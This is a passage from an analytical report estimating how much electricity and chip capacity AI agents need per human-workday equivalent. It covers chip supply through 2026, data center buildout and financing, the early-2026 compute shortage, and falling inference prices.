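Even the revised estimate is far above the energy use measured in serving. Twenty kilowatt-hours for 12 million tokens is about 6 joules per token. The AgentPerf results that NVIDIA published imply about 0.024 joules per token on GB300s and 0.56 on H200s, including cooling and other equipment. The price-based estimate is about 250 times the GB300 figure and 11 times the H200 figure.

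Some of the gap comes from outdated or inconsistent inputs. The 60% share for running the model is based on gross margins of 33% to 42% that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported. Nishball and colleagues put Anthropic's margin at over 70% by 2026, which lowers the share to 30% and halves the estimate.

The electricity share in the price-based model is also partly based on a higher electricity price than the one the model uses to convert dollars into energy. One source for the share is an estimate for a one-gigawatt data center that costs $35 billion to build and $1.3 billion a year to power. One gigawatt for a year is 8.76 terawatt-hours, so the $1.3 billion implies a price of about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the model converts dollars into energy at 6 cents. At 6 cents throughout, and with the building and chips paid off over four years, electricity is about 6% of the cost and the result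 halves again. The cost breakdown in *How Many Digital Employees* also gives a lower share. Electricity is about $30 of the $980 a month that a model provider charges for an agent, or 3%, compared with 7% in the price-based model.

The blended price also depends heavily on how much of the input comes from the cache. At Claude Opus 4.7's list prices and SemiAnalysis's ratio of input to output, the price is $1.40 when about 81% of the input comes from the cache. Quilici and colleagues report that coding agents get more than 95% of their input from the cache, which would lower the price to about $0.80.

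With $0.99 per million tokens, a 30% share for running the model and a 6% share for electricity, the calculation gives 3.6 kilowatt-hours. That is about twice the H200 measurement for the same number of tokens, which is good agreement for such an indirect method, but it is still 45 times the GB300 measurement. The remaining gap is probably due to a difference between models, because the prices are for a closed frontier model and the benchmark ran DeepSeek V4 Pro. Li and Bye's results imply that a frontier agent needs 11 to 57 times as much hardware as a DeepSeek agent, a range that includes 45. But if their figure for frontier agents also comes partly from prices, this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

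The price-based method is the only one of these methods that works for any model with a published price, and it includes idle chips and spare capacity, which prices have to cover but benchmarks leave out. But electricity is a small share of what customers pay, so a modest error in the assumed profit or chip cost causes a large error in the energy estimate. The method can also underestimate energy, because some providers sell subscriptions below cost and because cached tokens may account for a larger share of the energy than of the bill. Cached tokens account for about 94% of a typical request's energy in the model by Vartziotis and colleagues, but about 60% of the cost at list prices in Zhu and colleagues' sample.

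### Estimates based on the human brain

Before agents did enough work to measure, analysts often estimated the number of digital workers by dividing the available computing power by that of a human brain, commonly put at 10^15 FLOP per second. Using that figure, Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would support about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI's own estimate is 7 million, which is 70 times as many, although it describes the difference as around 500 times. At OpenAI's power use, each of the 100,000 workers would use about 36 kilowatt-hours in eight hours of work.

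The brain is the only system known to be able to do all knowledge work, so its computing power gives a rough idea of how much is enough. Economic models made this approach more flexible. GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects growth, allows the computing power needed to run a digital worker to vary substantially from task to task.

Language models then turned out to need much less computing power for the work they can do. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. A model of that size writing 100 tokens a second performs 10^13 to 6 × 10^13 FLOP per second, or 1% to 6% of the brain figure. In METR's tests, such models finished many programming tasks faster than skilled professionals.

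Dividing a chip's FLOP per second by a fixed number, whether it comes from a brain or a model, also leaves out the chip's memory. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain too, and a tenfold error in them changes the estimated number of workers tenfold.

None of this settles how much computing power agents would need for work they can't yet do, because a task that no model can finish has no token count. Such a task might take much more computing power than today's agents use. The brain is still a possible guide for such work, but the comparison is too uncertain to support an estimate of electric power.

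### The estimates in one unit

The table lists each published worker count and the energy it implies for a workday. "Share" is the fraction of chips used to run agents in each estimate.

| Estimate | Chips | Share | Workers, as published | Kilowatt-hours per workday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain figure, from Epoch AI | OpenAI, 2025 | 44% | 0.1 million | 36 |
| Epoch AI, tokens | OpenAI, 2025 | 44% | 7 million (0.4–300 million) | 1.8 |
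| Milkweed | World, end of 2024 | 100% | 8 million | 4.4 |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | World, early 2026 | 60% | 6.8 million | 5.2 |
| Li and Bye, top models | Shipped 2025–2027 | 100% | 140–700 million | 3–15 |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Shipped 2025–2027 | 100% | 8 billion | 0.26 |
| Price-based model, first version | None | n/a | Any number | 840 |
| Price-based model, revised | None | n/a | Any number | 20 |

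The worker counts differ by a factor of 80,000, while the energy per workday differs by a factor of about 140, leaving out the withdrawn first version of the price-based model. Most of the disagreement over how many workers AI could replace therefore comes from which chips each estimate counts. Three of the totals happen to be near 7 million, though one covers a single company and the other two cover the world. If every AI chip in January 2026 had worked the way Epoch AI assumed OpenAI's did, the world's total would have been about 95 million.

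The remaining gap narrows when the estimates measure the same kind of work. Epoch AI and Milkweed measured work by how long tasks take people, so their estimates already include the agents' extra speed. Li and Bye and the 2026 article count an agent's hour as equal to a person's. If agents work about five times as fast as people and the extra output is useful, the 5.2 kilowatt-hours become about 1, and the 3 to 15 become 0.6 to 3. The price-based model, with its inputs corrected, gives 3.6. So for leading models on the chips of 2024 to 2026, different methods give roughly 1 to 5 kilowatt-hours per workday-equivalent. Part of the agreement comes from shared evidence, since several methods use METR's tasks or AI companies' prices, and nearly all the work they are based on is programming or analysis.

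Readers can check a new estimate against these figures by dividing the energy its chips use in a week by the number of human workdays they are supposed to replace in that week. A result between 1 and 5 kilowatt-hours per workday fits what is known about leading models on today's mix of chips. A result under about 0.5 requires an efficient open model, Blackwell racks or newer hardware, and an estimate that low for a closed frontier model needs an explanation. A result over 10 means that each agent uses most of a chip for the whole day. This is possible at very high speeds, but more often someone has treated a price as a cost or a cached token as a new one.

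Estimates also differ in whether their headline number counts agents, hours or finished work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, for example, projects about a million copies of a superintelligent AI running on 6% of one company's chips. Each copy would think 50 times as fast as a person, so together they would do as many hours of human thinking as 50 million people working around the clock.

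## Whether chips and data centers under construction would be enough

If agents did all the work of a billion knowledge workers during office hours, they would draw 125 to 625 gigawatts, at 1 to 5 kilowatt-hours per workday-equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Manufacturers have sold many more chips since then, and data center companies are building quickly, but agents will get only part of the new capacity.

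### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total AI chip sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Fewer were running, because chips take weeks or months to install. About 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if installation lags sales by one quarter, or about 12 million if it lags by two. The Decoder reported 15 million in January 2026, which probably leaves out sales from the last quarter of 2025.

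The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

This trend gives a rough total for the end of 2026. Voronoi's *Ranked* shows sales of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, of which Nvidia sold 2.96 million and Google 976,000. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the four quarters of 2026 add, in millions,

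5.7 + 7.1 + 9.0 + 11.3 ≈ 33

which brings the total to about 53 million. With a one-quarter lag, about 42 million of them would be running at the end of the year.

Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is twice Google's figure from three quarters earlier, which fits the trend of 2.5-fold annual growth. But Broadcom's shipments doubled in that quarter alone, so they had barely grown in the two quarters before it, and a single quarter's figure can be misleading.

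Converting chips into gigawatts adds more uncertainty. OpenAI's reported capacity implies about 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent, so 33 million more would need 36 gigawatts, for a total of 66. Spending suggests a lower total. Epoch AI expects the industry's spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information, and Epoch AI estimates about $35 billion for a 1.1-gigawatt site that Amazon runs for Anthropic. At those prices, $1 trillion would buy 20 to 31 gigawatts, for a total of 50 to 61. Many chips sold late in the year won't be running until 2027, so about 50 gigawatts of running capacity is a reasonable central estimate for the end of 2026.

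### The largest sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists sites by IT power, the electricity available to the computing hardware. Cooling and electrical losses add 20% to 40% at peak. The table shows the three largest sites running in November 2026 and the five with the largest planned size.

| Site | Main user | Running, in megawatts | Planned, in megawatts | Completion |
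|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | xAI | 946 | 1,531 | 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 | Under 1,531 | n/a |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | Under 824 | 2,263 | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | Under 824 | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Hyperion | Meta | Under 824 | 1,632 | 2028 |

Epoch AI infers these numbers from permits, company disclosures and satellite images, often by measuring the cooling equipment visible at a site. It expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The ranking also depends on the measure used. New Carlisle has the most power, but a November report summarized in Epoch AI's *AI chips* calls Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data center, apparently by computing capacity.

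If Microsoft filled Fairwater Wisconsin with GB300s and the AI chips drew 57% of the IT power, as in the tests by Luo and colleagues, the site could serve about 79 million agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro at the rates in the June benchmark. That assumes contexts of 27,000 tokens. With contexts of 119,000 tokens, it could serve about 18 million. If each agent needed 370 to 1,900 watts, as Li and Bye's estimate implies for today's top models, the site could serve only 1.4 to 7 million.

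The five largest planned sites total 9.1 gigawatts of IT power, or 11 to 13 gigawatts with cooling and losses. That is about a quarter of the capacity already running worldwide, so most of the supply will come from smaller sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the group's tracker covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, so a worldwide total has to come from chip sales.

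The largest sites may also start growing more slowly. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. At that pace, a site would reach Fairwater's 2,263 megawatts around October 2027, but Epoch AI expects Microsoft to finish Fairwater in the second quarter of 2028. Developers can go from empty land to a working site in under two years, so to open before Fairwater, a bigger site would have to be under construction already or start very soon. Total capacity could still keep growing at its past rate if companies build more sites of moderate size.

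### Announced, financed and running capacity

Companies describe their plans in gigawatts long before any chips are running. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 by the end of 2027, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, a little more slowly than in the previous two years. Stargate, OpenAI's joint venture with Oracle and SoftBank, had planned about 7 of a targeted 10 gigawatts by May 2026, Quartz (2026) reports. Six months later, the largest Stargate site then running, in Abilene, had 0.8 gigawatts.

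Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to an OpenAI memo. In April 2026 it signed expansions of several gigawatts with Amazon and Google, including a target of bringing one gigawatt of Amazon's Trainium chips online that year. Outside forecasters expected Anthropic and OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, but this does not increase the world's supply of chips.

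Adding up company plans would count some buildings more than once. New Carlisle is in both Amazon's total and Anthropic's, and Stargate's sites appear in both Oracle's plans and OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and they rent much of it to AI developers. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, though it owns none of the five largest planned sites.

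Spending is a better guide than announcements to what companies will build. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, and Quartz cites a projection of $600 to $700 billion for 2026. In March 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said he expected at least $1 trillion in revenue from the company's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips through 2027 (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). A gigawatt of data center costs at most about $50 billion, including the chips, so $1 trillion of chips would fill more than 20 gigawatts, though some of those chips are already running.

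### What limits the buildout

Memory was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most high-bandwidth memory and ship it to the chip manufacturer TSMC for packaging, which is also scarce. A Micron executive called the shortage the "most significant disconnect between demand and supply" of their 25 years in the industry. AI chip makers already buy nearly all of this memory, so AI chip production will grow only as fast as the memory makers and TSMC add factory capacity.

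A finished chip also needs a site with power. Data centers running at 50 gigawatts all year would use about 440 terawatt-hours, or 1.4% of the world's electricity, so there is enough generation in total. The difficulty is getting hundreds of megawatts to one place. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that an empty parcel of land can't substitute for a site with a large grid connection. Developers also need permits, so local opposition can delay a project that already has money and chips. Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack are working with several developers on five sites of 168 to 430 megawatts in different power markets. This lets them build in parallel instead of waiting for one large connection.

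Analysts disagree about whether money is also a limit. The Information argues that capital, rather than computing power, is becoming the main bottleneck. Epoch AI argues the opposite for the near term, using Anthropic as a test case. Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in US computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Its partners have since arranged nearly $50 billion in debt.

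The largest loan pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the equipment in stages and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders, who can claim the equipment if the payments stop. Broadcom has promised to cover most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 8.5% interest on the $4.5 billion without that promise, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion.

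The five Fluidstack sites raised another $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity, with Google backing part of the rent. Together, the two sets of loans come to at most about $45 billion per gigawatt, close to Huang's estimate. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe the equipment loan as the first in a program for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At $45 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would take about $900 billion.

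Anthropic's case shows that lenders will finance a fast-growing developer when Google or Broadcom shares the risk. It is weaker evidence about smaller cloud companies without such backers, including Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, whose executives were sources for The Information. Even the largest companies have less spare cash than they did. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026.

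Financing is likely to matter more later in the decade. AI spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI estimates that once the top developers use most of the world's AI chips, continuing to quadruple their computing power every year would require capital spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. It considers that possible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, is more optimistic and concludes that existing trends in computing and energy could continue to 2030. The report lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

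### How much of the supply could run agents

Most of the world's AI chips don't run frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the total in operation at the end of 2025. The AI labs inside Google and Meta used about 15% more, and cloud providers' own services running OpenAI and Anthropic models may have used up to another 5%. In mid-2025, Meta divided its chips about equally between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and ads. About half of Google's computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which includes both outside customers and business use of its Gemini models. Much of the rest worldwide probably goes to smaller developers, open models, and models for images, biology or robotics.

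Frontier developers also need chips for training and experiments. If the five labs and the cloud services have about 45% of the world's AI computing power, and they all use 44% of it to run models, as Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI in 2025, then

45% × 44% ≈ 20%

of the world total runs frontier models. This matches the 20% that Li and Bye assumed for paying customers. Some of it answers chat questions rather than running agents, so 20% is probably above what agents had at the end of 2025.

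Agents' share of AI computing power could grow quickly. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If two developers with 20% of the world's AI computing power quadrupled theirs every year while the total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Employers who can replace expensive labor would also outbid many current users. The 60% that *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* assigns to running models is a plausible upper estimate, though it would leave much less for training.

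### Comparing supply with demand

With 50 gigawatts running at the end of 2026, agents would get 10 gigawatts at a 20% share and 30 gigawatts at a 60% share. The table compares this with the power needed to do 10%, 50% and 100% of a billion people's knowledge work. The first two rows use the June benchmark and assume one agent per worker. The last two assume that leading models use 1 to 5 kilowatt-hours to do the equivalent of one workday.

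| Case | Gigawatts for 10% | For 50% | For 100% | Share of the work 10 GW covers | Share 30 GW covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s, short contexts | 3.3 | 16 | 33 | 30% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s, long contexts | 14 | 70 | 140 | 7% | 21% |
| Leading models, work spread evenly over the year | 3–14 | 14–71 | 29–143 | 7–35% | 21–100% |
| Leading models, office hours only | 13–63 | 63–313 | 125–625 | 2–8% | 5–24% |

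The first two rows overstate the supply. They assume that every chip is a GB300, while much of the running stock is older. They are also based on the power chips actually drew and an overhead factor of two, while the 30 gigawatts for 2025 is based on each chip's rated maximum and a factor of 2.5. Correcting for the differences in power measurement and overhead would cut the covered shares nearly in half.

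The chips running at the end of 2026 could probably do 10% of knowledge work if employers accepted an efficient open model with short contexts. If agents used leading models during office hours, they would need more than 20% of the chips to do that much work. They could do it with 60% of the chips if the equivalent of a workday took no more than about 2.4 kilowatt-hours. Leading models couldn't do half of knowledge work unless agents had most of the chips and much of the work could wait for nights and weekends.

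The date when supply catches up depends on how fast the capacity to run agents grows. It could keep up the 4.6-fold annual pace that Li found, or slow to the 2.6-fold pace of 8-bit operations. The time needed to reach a given share of the work is

years = ln(target share / share covered now) / ln(annual growth factor)

This gives the dates below for leading models in office hours, assuming agents get 20% of the world's AI computing power and cover 1.6% to 8% of the work at the end of 2026.

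| Share of knowledge work | If agent capacity grows 4.6-fold a year | If it grows 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Early 2027 to early 2028 | Early 2027 to late 2028 |
| 50% | Early 2028 to spring 2029 | Late 2028 to mid-2030 |
| 100% | Mid-2028 to late 2029 | Mid-2029 to spring 2031 |

Giving agents 60% of the computing power instead of 20% would bring each date forward by about 9 to 14 months. Spreading the work evenly over the year would bring the dates forward by 12 to 19 months. The calculation assumes that energy per workday falls from its 2026 level only through better hardware, so the dates would be later if employers switched to larger models or gave agents longer contexts as chips improved.

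Supply would catch up with American demand much sooner than with worldwide demand. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which has about 100 million of the world's billion knowledge workers. If chips there served only American employers, 20% of the chips would provide about 7 gigawatts, enough for 12% to 58% of American knowledge work in office hours with leading models. The top of that range is close to all the work Americans can do remotely, if the models were good enough to do it. China has about 10% of the computing power by Epoch AI's count, including chips it makes itself, but well over a tenth of the world's workers, so its employers would wait longer than the worldwide figures suggest.

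The later dates in the table also assume that construction keeps up. Chips get about 40% more energy-efficient in arithmetic each year, so if computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, the power needed for it grows about 1.9-fold. Starting from 50 gigawatts, it would reach 156 gigawatts in late 2028. The consulting firm McKinsey projects that demand for data centers could reach that level by 2030, The Information reports. If McKinsey's figure is closer to what companies manage to build, agents with 20% of the power would have 31 gigawatts in 2030. To do all knowledge work in office hours with that much power, they would have to use about 0.25 kilowatt-hours per workday, a quarter to a twentieth of what leading models use on the chips of 2024 to 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro already uses about 0.13 kilowatt-hours for 20 million tokens on GB300s, and Vera Rubin chips should cut the energy per agent about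 fivefold, so leading models could plausibly reach 0.25 by 2030 if running them doesn't take much more computing power.

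## What happens when demand for agents exceeds capacity

### The shortage of early 2026

Demand for agents outran the supply of chips in early 2026, when agents were doing perhaps 1% of the world's knowledge work. OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software calls its models, processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by the end of March, according to Wall Street Journal figures summarized in The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. At 20 million tokens per workday-equivalent, 15 billion a minute would match about 1.6 million full-time workers if all the traffic were agent work. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $30 billion in April, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. At $0.99 per million tokens, $30 billion a year would buy enough tokens to do the work of about 6 million people. The true number could be higher because subscribers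 get more tokens per dollar, or lower because many tokens go to uses other than agents.

The price of renting an Nvidia Blackwell chip rose 48% in two months, from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour. H100 rental prices rose too, though most analysts had expected them to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the price of a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis sells this data and brokers some rentals, so it has a stake in the market, but the Blackwell figures come from a different price index and also show an increase.

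Part of the problem was supply. Contract prices for ordinary computer memory were on track to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped planned clusters. AI developers renewed their old H100 contracts, which kept those chips off the market. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

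Customers first noticed the shortage through outages and usage limits. Over the 90 days to April 8, Anthropic's API was available 98.95% of the time, or about 23 hours of downtime. Established cloud providers aim for 99.99%, which would be 13 minutes of downtime over the same period. OpenAI announced that it would close its video app Sora, partly to free chips for coding and business products. GitHub capped heavy use of its Copilot coding tool, Windsurf replaced its credits with daily and weekly quotas, and OpenAI began charging companies by the token for Codex. Anthropic made session limits run out faster at peak hours and temporarily doubled off-peak allowances, which moved some work to hours when chips were idle.

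Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who used to lead computing research at RAND's AI center, explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* why AI companies limited use before they raised prices. An internet service can charge everyone $20 a month because a heavy user costs it little more than a light one. With AI, ten times the use costs the provider roughly ten times as much. Heim thinks companies preferred limits because every subscriber kept some access. Raising prices was also risky while developers were competing for users, though he expects prices to rise eventually. Developers cannot avoid shortages just by building more, because they can't forecast demand well and would have to pay for idle chips.

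More capacity had arrived by autumn, but Epoch AI wrote in an overview updated on November 18 that demand for AI chips "continues to outstrip supply". Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Developers also buy chips for training and future growth, so a continuing chip shortage doesn't mean users still faced limits as tight as in April. In the spring, Bank of America's analysts expected demand to exceed supply through at least 2029.

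### Which work gets the chips

When chips are scarce and the price is free to rise, employers with the most valuable work outbid the rest. Using an agent pays if

cost of a person doing the task / chip-hours the agent needs > price of a chip-hour

An agent would need about 0.9 to 4.5 H100-hours to do a day of work, based on the earlier estimate of 1 to 5 kilowatt-hours per workday-equivalent and 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent. At the March price of $2.35 per H100-hour, the chips would cost $2 to $11. The table shows how high the hourly chip price could go before a person became cheaper. The first row assumes a person costs $120 an hour, about what a software engineer costs, and the other two rows use illustrative figures.

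| Cost of a person's workday | Break-even price of an H100-hour |
|---|---|
| $960 | $210–1,060 |
| $200 | $44–220 |
| $30 | $6.60–33 |

If the price tripled, employers might stop using agents for work that costs $30 a day, while software companies would have no reason to cut back. Agents would therefore go first to expensive work in rich countries. The calculation leaves out the model developer's profit, the cost of checking the work and the tasks agents fail, all of which lower the break-even price.

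SemiAnalysis similarly concludes from its own use of agents that if they return 5 to 10 times their cost, chip rents can rise a long way before customers use less. Its analysts may get that return, but much use is worth far less. At JetBrains, doubling an engineer's token use was associated with only about 10% more code changes. A higher price would probably cut that kind of use early, whereas a quota stops valuable and trivial tasks alike once the user reaches the limit. When OpenAI began charging for Codex by the token, companies gained a reason to choose which tasks were worth running.

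### The falling cost of a fixed level of performance

The other way to relieve a shortage is to do the same work with less computing. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for about 0.04 cents a question.

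The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation is that developers charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Part of the early drop would then come from shrinking profit margins and wouldn't reduce the chips or electricity needed. Roodman and Bye also caution that benchmark costs are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

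Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, compared benchmark prices in a similar way and found a 5- to 10-fold fall each year for frontier models. Studies of market prices find smaller falls. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) adjusts list prices for ability, speed and context length and finds a fall of 71% a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, made a similar adjustment to 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that prices fell by about half each year. The price per completed task did not clearly fall, because reasoning models used more tokens, which offset the lower price per token.

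| What the measure holds constant | Source | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, cheapest model | Roodman and Bye | 13-fold (92%) |
| Benchmark score, frontier models | Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold (80–90%) |
| Ability, speed and other features | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.4-fold (71%) |
| Ability | Zhu | 2.1-fold (52%) |
| Nothing (average price paid per token) | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 17% |
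| The model itself | Zhu | 10% |
| A completed task | Zhu | No clear fall |

The choice of benchmarks also affects the index's rate of change, which shifted by two-thirds when Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models hardly changed. The 13-fold figure depends on benchmark scores too, so leaked questions could also affect it.

Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, and customers switch. The price of a given ability fell 71% while the average price paid fell 17%, so most of the gain went into better models. An employer who stayed with early 2026 performance would need far fewer chips each year, but few customers seem to do that.

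### Why cheaper tokens may use more power

Cheaper AI attracts more use, and the increase can outweigh the saving. Energy economists call this the rebound effect. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were raising Britain's use of coal. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is constant,

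change in total energy = f^ε / g

where f is the factor by which the price falls, g the factor by which the energy for each unit of work falls, and ε the elasticity. When energy falls as fast as price, total energy rises only if the elasticity is above 1.

Most writers on AI assume that demand for inference is elastic. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) expects this because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold. Neither measures the elasticity. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) gathers the closest measurements, all for rented cloud computers. One study put the elasticity at 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, a recent one found averages between 0.63 and 0.94, and a third found about 0.5.

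On these figures, demand for computing looks inelastic, but the price of AI can fall faster than the energy it uses per unit of output, because lower profit margins and cheaper chips reduce the price without saving electricity. The table applies the formula to a 13-fold fall in price, first with an equal fall in energy per unit and then, as an illustration, with a fivefold one. A result above 1 means total energy use rises.

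| Elasticity | Energy per unit of work falls 13-fold | It falls 5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.63 | 0.39 | 1.0 |
| 0.94 | 0.86 | 2.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 4.3 |

Demand can also grow for reasons other than price. OpenAI's API traffic rose 2.5-fold in about half a year while chip rental prices rose, most likely because agents had become good enough for more kinds of work. A price elasticity does not capture that growth. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites a similar, earlier case at Meta as an example of rebound. In 2022 Meta's researchers reported that the company's electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because engineers found new uses for the models. It is hard to tell how many of those uses would have appeared without those gains.

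During a shortage, better efficiency saves almost no electricity. A chip that finishes its work sooner starts on the next customer's work, so the chips stay busy and the industry's power use still depends on the number of chips running.

### Whether inference costs stay a burden

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that recent AI progress has raised the cost of each use, which developers can't spread over many users. Much of that progress came from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practices on problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever worked. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* shows that for OpenAI's first reasoning model, RL training raised scores a little at a fixed length of reasoning, while letting the model reason about 30 times as long raised them more. The training added only about 1% to the cost of making the model, but the longer reasoning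 multiplies the cost of every use.

Ord then compares the two ways of raising a model's score. In OpenAI's charts, using 100 times more computing to answer the questions raised a model's score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more RL training, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take about 10,000 times more. Such increases were practical while RL was a tiny part of training. Once RL uses as much computing as the rest of training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training computing by 5.5 (from 1 + 1 to 1 + 10). Ord concludes that developers will have to rely mainly on longer reasoning, which customers will pay for each time they use the model.

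In the later article on agents' hourly costs, Ord looked for the task length at which each model was cheapest per hour of human work. The lowest rates ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3. Near the limit of what the models could do, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350, nearly three times the price of a human engineer. He expects the length of the tasks companies use agents for to lag further and further behind the length the best agents can manage.

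In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain agrees that extra computing at the time of use is often a better buy than extra reinforcement learning, and that costs can be high at first. But they don't stay high, because the price of a given ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Developers train smaller models on the output of larger ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and run them on better chips with better software. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. If prices fell 10-fold a year, a job that cost $50,000 when an AI first managed it would cost $500 two years later.

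Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, so Ord had to read slopes from a few points. Training methods have probably improved since, and in one study at a much smaller scale, changing the RL algorithm more than doubled the slope. But Denain concedes that the price may fall more slowly in future. Very small models may never make good general agents, and models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and may look better on benchmarks than they are.

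Much of the disagreement depends on how long an employer is willing to wait. If o3's $350 an hour fell 5- to 10-fold a year, it would reach the human price of $120 in six to eight months and a tenth of that price in about a year and a half to two years. A wait that long could delay agents replacing a kind of work but would rarely prevent it. Ord's hourly figures, which are based on spending limits, are also probably too high.

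However, Ord's account better describes the power supply that developers need. Each new model can do work that no other model can, and the customers who move to it keep paying the launch price. That would explain why Zhu found no clear fall in the price per task even as the price of a given ability halved. Energy use could then stay at roughly 1 to 5 kilowatt-hours per workday-equivalent for the hardest work, while falling quickly for work that an older, cheaper model can already do.

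### Wages and the cost of computing

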